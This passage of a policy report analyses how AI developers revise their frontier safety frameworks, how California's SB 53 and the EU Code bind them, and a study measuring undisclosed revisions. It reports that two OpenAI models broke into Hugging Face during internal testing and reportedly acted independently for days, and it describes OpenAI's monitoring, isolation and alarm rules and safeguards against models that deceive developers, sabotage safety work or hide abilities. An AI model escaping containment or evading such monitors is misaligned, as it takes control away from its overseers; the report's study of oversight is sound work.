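- two named officials responsible for decisions, and protection for employees who report breaches.

Meta also widened the range of models the framework covers. Since March 2025, the framework had applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. It now also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model likely to be more capable than Meta's own earlier models in a catastrophic risk area. The framework can therefore again cover a model that only catches up with a competitor's.

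Some of Meta's additions are more specific than what other developers offer. Like DeepMind, Meta asks whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it suggests that, to show this, models would have to repeatedly master new benchmarks in several fields within six months of their publication. Meta also gives figures for the tendencies of its more capable models, including a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, the test that xAI dropped from its release criteria nearly three months later. Meta presents these figures as examples that it may revise, so they are less binding than xAI's limits were.

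The law clearly influenced Meta's new framework. The framework uses SB 53's computing threshold and its way of counting towards it. The conditions for reviewing the framework early closely follow the EU Code, which Meta refused to sign. But Meta did not adopt the Code's fourth specified risk, harmful manipulation, and it set no thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, arguing that access to materials is a bigger obstacle to nuclear weapons than expertise. Meta's earlier framework had promised less on many of these subjects, so the legal minimum mostly strengthened its commitments.

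### DeepMind strengthens, Naver replaces its schedule

Version 3.1 of DeepMind's safety framework is the best evidence that developers sometimes strengthen their commitments. Of the 39 commitments that Zhu traced from version 3.0, DeepMind left 23 materially unchanged, strengthened ten and weakened six. It also added 11. In version 3.0, seven months earlier, it had weakened 17 commitments and strengthened seven.

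Those figures show the direction of most of the changes but not their importance. Zhu counts each commitment once, whether it concerns the wording of a report or the release of a dangerous model, and he does not quote the passages that changed in version 3.1. He also compares version 3.1 only with version 3.0, so a strengthened commitment might go further than anything DeepMind had promised before, or it might restore something DeepMind had removed in September 2025. Version 3.1 improves on version 3.0 by this count but may still be weaker than version 2.0.

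DeepMind described the revision in a six-item changelog within the document. Zhu's stricter standard requires an account to identify both the commitment and the direction of change. By that standard, the changelog fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. It would have given readers an accurate impression of the revision overall but misled them about the parts that got weaker. Version 3.1 was still DeepMind's latest in Zhu's collection in September 2026.

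Naver, a South Korean internet company, revised its framework in July. It had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In version 2.0, it replaced this schedule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Naver said in its press release that criteria for context, use and impact were replacing "a single performance-based criterion".

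There is a case for that, because a model's danger depends on how people use it as well as on its general performance. But the old rule specified when Naver should test again, so outsiders could have noticed if a quarter passed without an evaluation. The count of nine additions is probably too high, because the 2024 framework is public only as a summary page in English, and some commitments that look new may have been in the full original.

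### OpenAI tightens its practice before its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came under pressure in July 2026, after two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a model can reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks by carrying out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

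On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached this level. It reported the finding eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks also remained paused, but some training and evaluation of Astra continued under new security requirements.

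It is hard to say whether this was the halt that the framework demands. The clause applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra. The clause also requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, not to finish installing them, so it may require little more than a written standard. By 18 August OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, so it could argue that it had already met the condition for continuing.

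The practices that OpenAI announced were stricter than those they replaced:

- **Isolation.** Tasks that run code written by a model need stronger barriers around them, and OpenAI added controls to keep a single breach from giving a model access to the internet.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra the requirement covers all use with tools.
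- **Response to alarms.** If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Alignment.** OpenAI requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored, and said that the security work had delayed its research. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less demanding measures.

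But OpenAI put the new requirements in a post rather than in the framework. It said that it "will evolve our Preparedness Framework" to bring the safeguards together, but gave no date. In Zhu's collection, version 2 from April 2025 was still the latest in September. In May, when it published a separate document for legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) had said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework was therefore older and less demanding than the practices that OpenAI had built on it.

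OpenAI can drop the requirements more easily if they appear only in a post rather than in its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification only for changes to its framework, so while the 30-minute rule existed only in a post, OpenAI could extend the 30 minutes to a day without having to explain why. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not lawfully invent the rule or claim to follow it after abandoning it.

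The promised rewrite could also change the clause on halting development. OpenAI said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, which suggests additions, but it did not promise to keep the requirement to "halt further development", the framework's strictest. It announced the rewrite less than two weeks after finding that a model might trigger that requirement. If the new version includes the monitoring rules but replaces the halt requirement with a duty to develop under safeguards, as Meta did in April, the framework will be stronger for the models OpenAI is training but weaker for a model it ought to stop training.

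## Which document does the law bind?

The requirement to halt development appears only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not use to comply with SB 53. It published a separate framework for that in May 2026, as Anthropic had done the previous December. Each company now has a statutory framework that it designates for legal compliance and a voluntary one that it describes as going beyond its legal duties. SB 53 probably requires a developer to follow, and explain changes to, only the statutory framework. If so, Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment without giving California any reason.

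### Why have two frameworks?

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it wrote that it would use the document to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In the same announcement, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. By commitments it meant transparency practices, such as publishing a framework, and not promises like the pause, which Anthropic gave up about two months later.

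OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* designates itself as the company's framework under SB 53. In the EU, it is only the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI must give to the AI Office. OpenAI has three frameworks in all, and the public can read two of them.

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping statutory and voluntary frameworks separate. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so every promise in a statutory framework carries a risk of penalties. A company can reduce that risk only by promising less, unless it keeps the stronger promises in a separate voluntary framework. Anthropic also says it wants its policy to focus on the most important measures rather than "address every obligation we face".

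Gallagher, of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, takes a much darker view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, and argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because it designed the framework to be easy to follow. On this view, the law enforces the vague promises but not the detailed ones. This criticism is compatible with the defence of having two documents, because the arrangement lets a company keep a strong voluntary promise and also lets it drop that promise whenever it wants.

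### Does the duty to explain cover the voluntary framework?

The best argument for a broad reading is that SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, rather than as whichever document a developer nominates. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets out how the company identifies and evaluates catastrophic risks and decides whether to develop and release models, which sounds much like the statutory definition. Anthropic accepts that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain roughly what SB 53 requires in the regular summaries developers send to the state.

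The broad reading fits OpenAI even better. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. Also, if a developer could exempt a document just by calling it voluntary, it could put everything of value in that document.

The narrow reading relies on SB 53 attaching its duties to a single document. A large developer must write, publish and comply with "a" framework, and must justify material modifications to "its" framework. That framework must cover ten subjects, and Anthropic's voluntary policy would probably not meet this requirement alone because it no longer covers cyberattacks. Fairness is also a consideration, because a company that can be fined for departing from its framework needs to know which document counts.

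Anthropic makes a further argument in a footnote, where it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and says that it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance frameworks. This argument is weaker than it seems, because any event on that scale would also kill more than 50 people. A policy for managing the larger danger therefore manages part of the risk that California defines.

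The narrow reading is still more likely to succeed, particularly for Anthropic, which designated its statutory framework before the law took effect. Gallagher accepts that Anthropic's voluntary policy is not legally binding, although a watchdog would benefit from the opposite conclusion. The appendix that OpenAI refers to is the best candidate for an exception, because a developer that relies on another document for required content arguably makes that content part of its framework. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

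The choice of reading makes little practical difference for the pause. Under the broad reading, Anthropic owed California a justification within 30 days, and the long post it published with version 3.0 would have been enough. The reading matters more for the changes Anthropic did not explain. Anthropic gave no reason for removing cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, and the Attorney General could ask whether its justification was adequate without one only if the broad reading applies. That reading would also make the policy's promises enforceable, so Anthropic could face a penalty for publishing a Risk Report late.

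Even on the narrow reading, the law still partly covers a voluntary framework, because the ban on misleading statements applies wherever a developer makes them. OpenAI could not legally keep its halt requirement on its website after secretly deciding to ignore it, but it could delete the requirement without giving a reason.

Anthropic has promised to publish each new version of its voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect, and to record what changed. This deadline is stricter than California's 30 days, but on the narrow reading nobody can enforce it.

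### How the documents differ

The voluntary and statutory frameworks overlap heavily on thresholds and much less on consequences.

| | Anthropic, voluntary (version 3.4) | Anthropic, statutory (version 2) | OpenAI, voluntary (version 2) | OpenAI, statutory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
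| Thresholds | Two for weapons and one for each other risk | Tiers for each category | "High" and "Critical" | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control |
| Models | Public models, and internal ones with much greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Frontier models | No legal computing threshold | Released models that the two laws cover, and some internal use |
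| Consequences | ASL-3 protections for weapons risks; Risk Reports; delay in some competitive situations | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher | Safeguards at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

OpenAI copied much of its statutory text from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The statutory text's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the framework's "Critical" threshold almost word for word. Its middle tier resembles the "High" threshold, except that the model must now give a substantial boost "to small organizations". A model that mainly helped a large criminal group might therefore reach "High" in the voluntary framework without clearly reaching the statutory middle tier.

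The same top tier has different consequences in the two documents. Under the Preparedness Framework, it triggers the halt to development. Under the statutory framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model while its remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which implies it otherwise would not, but it never commits to stopping. OpenAI also makes the "holistic" judgement of what is acceptable.

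The statutory framework also covers unreleased models less fully. OpenAI applies it to models used internally only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 requires developers to address risks from internal use more generally. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing, so the framework is weakest in the situation that led to that incident.

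### Did the risks named in law survive?

The statutory frameworks cover several risks that the voluntary ones omit. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, although the company had stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. These examples might suggest that a commitment stays in place when a rule prescribes content, but not when developers only have a duty to explain.

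There is good evidence that the legal texts shaped the list of risks. In an example framework that METR (2025) drew from the EU Code and SB 53, the four main categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Both companies now use essentially the same four. The EU Code covers manipulation, but SB 53 does not. Anthropic's December announcement did not mention manipulation, but by July the company's public summary of its compliance framework included it.

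However, OpenAI restored some of these risks in little more than name. It sets no capability tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues, much as it did in 2025 to justify removing persuasion, that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also lists nuclear and radiological weapons but defines tiers only for biological and chemical ones. OpenAI says that building a nuclear weapon requires classified expertise and scarce materials, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. This is reasonable, but the Preparedness Framework already treated these weapons as a research topic and set no thresholds for them. The EU Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, though its admission that it is still in the "early stages" of assessing manipulation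 makes that doubtful.

The comparison is also a poor test of the duty to explain. OpenAI dropped persuasion before SB 53 became law, and on the narrow reading the duty did not cover Anthropic's removals either. Both developers removed risks from documents that neither requirement clearly covered. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that when a rule names a risk, developers keep that risk in the document they use to comply, though not necessarily with a threshold or a consequence.

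### What relocation can cost

Anthropic's compliance framework already covered cyberattacks in December, two months before Anthropic removed them from its voluntary policy, so they did not simply move from one document to the other. A commitment on security audits is a better example of something that moved. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security. It expected the plans to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its controls, and periodic testing by "industry-renowned" experts who had proved themselves in competitions.

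Version 3.0 contains no such passage. Zhu found the nearest surviving text in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not connect the removed passage to this text in its account of version 3.0, so a reader would have had to search another document to learn that anything remained.

This move weakened the commitment, and almost any independent review would now satisfy it. But the new text is probably enforceable in California, which the old text probably was not. Zhu could compare the old passage only with the July 2026 edition of the compliance framework, so it is unclear what commitment that framework contained in February, when Anthropic removed the audits from its voluntary policy.

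### Four versions, of which one is public

That uncertainty arises because Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts it. The current version's changelog records the following history.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic says it changed | Related change to the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version | None |
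| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers in all four categories, including the first tiers for manipulation | Version 3.0, six days earlier |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons | Versions 3.1 and 3.3, 67 and 13 days earlier |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | The threshold for automated research, and minor terminology | Version 3.4, 16 days earlier |

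The most worrying gap concerns the March revision. Six days after rewriting its voluntary policy, Anthropic changed the tiers for every risk category in the document that the law most clearly binds. Its stated reason was to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers cannot tell from this whether the thresholds became easier or harder to reach, and they cannot check unless they saved a copy of the earlier version.

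The dates also suggest that Anthropic revises its voluntary policy first and then updates its statutory framework to match. In July it changed the framework's threshold for automated research, saying this aligned the framework with version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, which had narrowed that threshold. Anthropic thus justified changing a binding commitment by citing a non-binding policy, though readers who follow the reference will find a redline there, which is more than the law requires.

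Anthropic's current compliance framework goes beyond SB 53 in one respect. Anthropic promises to record material updates in a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its statutory framework. SB 53 requires the justification but not the changelog. Without the changelog, outsiders would not know that the March revision had changed every category.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

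A developer can also narrow a commitment without revising either document. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out that level of capability and applied the rating as a precaution.

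Under the Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating for cybersecurity triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model heavily for its own research. These safeguards are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety work or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

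OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified its intention in the system card. It interprets the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long stretches. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

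Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

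OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is the weakest part of its defence. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It accepted these imperfect tests as sufficient grounds to leave the safeguards off, even though it applied the stricter rating for hacking ability because it could not rule the danger out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own interpretation. In the system card, OpenAI also credits the model with "long-running tasks" and "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These phrases don't prove that the model could work alone for days, but they make it harder to be confident that it could not.

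If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework, the edit would have been a material change and a weakening, because it adds a second condition to the trigger. OpenAI instead put the condition in a report on a single model, so there was no new version of the framework for a changelog or redline to describe, and arguably no "modification" that SB 53 would require OpenAI to justify. OpenAI may always have intended the narrower rule, in which case it weakened nothing, but it told the public clearly about the condition only when it relied on that condition to release a model.

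Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. xAI's August 2025 framework included the 50 per cent limit on MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had carried out additional ones.

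The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in July Fortune reported no ruling or penalty. The argument resumed that month after the Hugging Face breach, in which the models had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach makes OpenAI's February defence very hard to use for the newer models, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

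Johnston also conceded that the framework's "Critical" threshold is open to dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI's statutory framework repeats this wording, so the same argument could arise there.

A complaint like the one in February would now face another obstacle. In its published reply to the Midas Project, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but not whether SB 53 covered it. Three months later, OpenAI designated a different document, which contains no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards at a given level of hacking ability. In February, Fortune described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding, but by July it was calling the framework voluntary.

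## How much of the change do developers disclose?

Both SB 53 and the EU Code rely on the developer's own account of a revision. Zhu's *Silent Revision* is the first attempt to measure how complete those accounts are. Of the revisions Zhu traced, eight came with an account. In those eight, developers identified 36 per cent of the material changes, mentioned 34 per cent too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed, and left out the other 30 per cent. Zhu also concludes that developers are less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them, but this finding is less certain because it depends heavily on one company and on a distinction on which the study's coders often disagreed.

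### What the study compared

The Midas Project had earlier created Watchtower, an online log of policy edits, including ones the companies did not announce. According to Gallagher, it also covers violations, so it can include a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI never edited its framework. But a log of unannounced edits can't show what share of all changes goes unannounced without a count of the announced ones.

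Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers. Nine of these files had replaced an earlier one without a new version number. He also collected nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework, to check whether commitments missing from a framework had moved elsewhere. He then gathered each developer's account of each revision. He counted only accounts published by the company itself, so an employee's personal post does not improve the company's score.

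Seven of the developers have published at least two numbered or dated versions, making nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, of which Zhu traced twelve. He left out the five pairs for which Anthropic published a redline because he reasoned that a redline shows every edit, though he later traced one of them as a test. The twelve also leave out Anthropic's version 2.1 and DeepMind's version 2.0. Four of the traced pairs are xAI's and come with no account of the changes, so only eight pairs can be used to judge how complete the developers' accounts are.

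For each pair, Zhu looked for the counterpart of every commitment in the old version, then searched the new version for commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries. He classed each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. For every material change he then asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were four possible answers:

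- **Announced.** Meta's changelog reported that the measure for a "high" rating had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its capability definitions, but not that it had removed the dates and the figure from its threshold for automated research.
- **Silent.** OpenAI published a list of changes and left out the end of its commitment to give researchers and governments access.
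- **No changelog.** All of xAI's revisions fall here.

The first category is broader than it sounds. Zhu counts a change as announced if the developer named a recognisable group of commitments and the direction in which they had moved. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", which version 3.0 dropped. This removal qualifies because Anthropic's post said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", although readers could not have learned from that phrase that Anthropic had ever promised to delete model weights.

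### The silent revision rate, worked through

Zhu calls the share of material changes that a developer fails to identify the silent revision rate, and he calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The difference between the two is the share of changes that the developer partly announced.

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its April 2025 revision. It weakened or removed 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. Zhu found that OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and left out ten. The strict non-disclosure rate, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, is therefore 24/42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 10/42, or 0.24.

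Some of these judgements are borderline. Zhu uses OpenAI's competitor clause as a model example of an announced weakening, because item 11 in OpenAI's list covers it. But in that item OpenAI wrote about "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system, and did not disclose that it might lower its own safeguards. By Zhu's definition, this looks more like a partial announcement. Reclassifying it would raise the strict rate to 25/42, or 0.60.

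OpenAI introduced its list with the words "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), told readers not to rely on it as a changelog. Many people will anyway, especially when they have to react quickly. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered experts' reactions the day after the update. Most critics who objected to a specific change chose the removal of persuasion or the competitor clause, both of which OpenAI had listed. Steven Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models was an exception, and nobody quoted in the article mentioned the lost commitment on outside access. One news article is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the worry that critics focus on the changes a company lists in its own summary.

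### Results by revision

| Revision | Form of account | Items listed | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | List | 11 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | List | 12 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Prose | 3 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
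| Microsoft, February 2026 | List | 6 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Prose | 3 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | List | 7 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | List | 6 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | Prose | 3 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

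Only DeepMind, in version 3.1, identified more than half of its changes. Across the eight revisions, Zhu gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 59 to 69 per cent for the strict rate and 26 to 35 per cent for the lenient rate. The strict rate was no lower in the revisions published after SB 53 took effect.

These totals understate silent changes because they exclude xAI, which published no account of its four revisions. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

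The way Zhu divides the text works in the opposite direction. Suppose Larkfield rewrites a paragraph about its safety committee and notes only that it has "updated governance procedures". That counts as one partly announced change if a coder treats the paragraph as one commitment, but as three if the coder splits it into three. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced even one of the changes in it. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20. By the strict measure, developers still identified none of the changes in about half of the sections they altered.

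### Are developers quieter about weakenings?

Most commitments that changed became weaker. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent when Zhu leaves out any one developer, and is still 70 per cent without the 54 commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

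The 75 per cent figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. Counting them all as strengthenings would reduce the share of weakenings to just under half, but that would overstate the improvements, because a new commitment can be trivial. Quoting 75 per cent alone is still unfair to a company like Meta, which added far more commitments than it weakened.

A separate review also found weakening in the most important kind of commitment, the promise to pause development at specified danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel that grades companies for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments of this kind.

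In his claim about openness, Zhu compares how often developers announced each kind of change. The following shares come from his counts for the eight revisions with an account.

| Kind of change | Number | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

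On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Developers therefore omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a change, they were less likely to make its direction clear if it was a weakening. Microsoft's note about "adjusting" the schedule for discussing its framework is a typical example.

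Much of the gap comes from DeepMind. In its two revisions, it identified none of its 23 weakenings by the strict standard, but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the gap shrinks to 65 per cent against 59, which could easily be chance. Leaving out Anthropic widens it to 79 per cent against 48. In 2024 Anthropic was slightly more open about its weakenings than its strengthenings. In its changelog, which it reprinted in later versions, Anthropic plainly states that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation and "scaled attacks".

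Zhu reports that a gap as large as the overall one would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.022). That test treats the 241 weakenings and strengthenings as independent, although changes in the same revision share an account and probably the people who wrote it. Zhu rejects the same test as too optimistic when he compares types of account. He also notes that the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. This is better evidence, but in four of those seven the developer had strengthened four commitments or fewer. The pattern is clear for DeepMind but unproven for developers in general.

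### Lists, prose and redlines

Developers that listed their changes did a little better than those that described them in prose, with strict rates of 61 and 70 per cent respectively. Zhu tested whether this gap could be due to chance by relabelling the eight revisions in all 56 possible ways, with three as prose and five as lists each time. The gap was at least as large as the observed one in 13 per cent of these arrangements, so the format may have made no difference.

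Longer accounts were not reliably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358, yet DeepMind identified a larger share of its changes. Most of Anthropic's account was what Stelling and colleagues call "extensive public reasoning". Anthropic did not mention, for example, that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. It also did not mention that a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model) would no longer trigger a full assessment.

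Zhu thinks the number of separate items matters more than length. A list writer has to tie each entry to something in the document, while a prose writer can discuss only the themes. Across the eight revisions, the rank correlation between the number of items and the strict rate is −0.58, where −1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate. The correlation for length in words is only −0.24.

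With only eight revisions, even −0.58 could be due to chance, and it shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. The number of items alone is a poor measure of disclosure. Microsoft and DeepMind each published a list of six items in about 300 words, but DeepMind identified 14 of its 27 changes and Microsoft only three of its 21. An item helps only if it names a commitment and describes what happened to it.

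Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines. Its version history includes them for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. To test what a redline adds, Zhu traced the next update, version 3.1, in full. He found 61 commitments and five material changes, of which four were weakenings and one was an addition. The redline shows all five. Anthropic also described the update in a website note and in a changelog inside the policy, where it called the changes "mostly clarificatory". Someone who read only these descriptions would have missed two of the five changes on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

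But readers of a redline have to work out for themselves which edits matter. This one has 15 marked passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic doesn't state anywhere the direction of two of the material changes. By the standard Zhu applies to other accounts, those two would be only partly announced. He still gives redlines a rate of zero, which he concedes is partly circular.

A redline would also have been less useful for version 3.0. When a company rewrites a document from scratch, a marked-up copy may show little more than all the old text crossed out and all the new text inserted. Readers then need a list that matches each old commitment to its replacement, and Zhu proposes requiring something close to this.

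Where a company discloses a change also matters. On its website, Anthropic presents version 2.1 as a set of minor updates to its thresholds. In the changelog at the end of the policy, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" one of its more important early promises, which was to define evaluations one safety level ahead. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. Only people who opened the document and read to the end would have seen this disclosure.

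### How far can the coding be trusted?

Zhu designed the codebook, made the final decisions and was the only human coder. A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually, then sampled 45 of the rest and changed one. He had the model code the full set three more times and re-examined 249 entries where at least one run disagreed with him. He also had fresh copies of the model code those 249 entries without seeing his answers.

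In this second round, Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced, and the lenient rate fell from 53 per cent to 30. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64, because it counts both categories as failures to identify the change. The lenient rate therefore depends much more on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and no mention.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured their agreement with him using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Values below 0.667 are usually considered too low even for tentative conclusions.

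| Question | Agreement of the two models with Zhu |
|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Did the commitment become stronger or weaker, or was it removed, relocated or added? | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the developer announce the change? | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The finding that most changes to existing commitments are weakenings is therefore better supported than any finding about disclosure. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. This had little effect on the overall strict rate, which on this sample was 52 and 55 per cent by the two models' codes and 58 per cent by Zhu's. But the disclosure gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, and Zhu does not report the gap under the two models' codes.

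All of these coders were Anthropic models, and Anthropic's two revisions supply 42 per cent of the changes. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic's strict rates of 56 and 67 per cent are close to the average. But a model from another company would have been a better check, and a second human better still. Zhu has published the texts, codes and instructions, so others can run both checks.

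The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has calculated the same rate for bank policies or aviation manuals, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually bad or typical of organisations describing their own revisions.

### Secrecy without a secret-keeper

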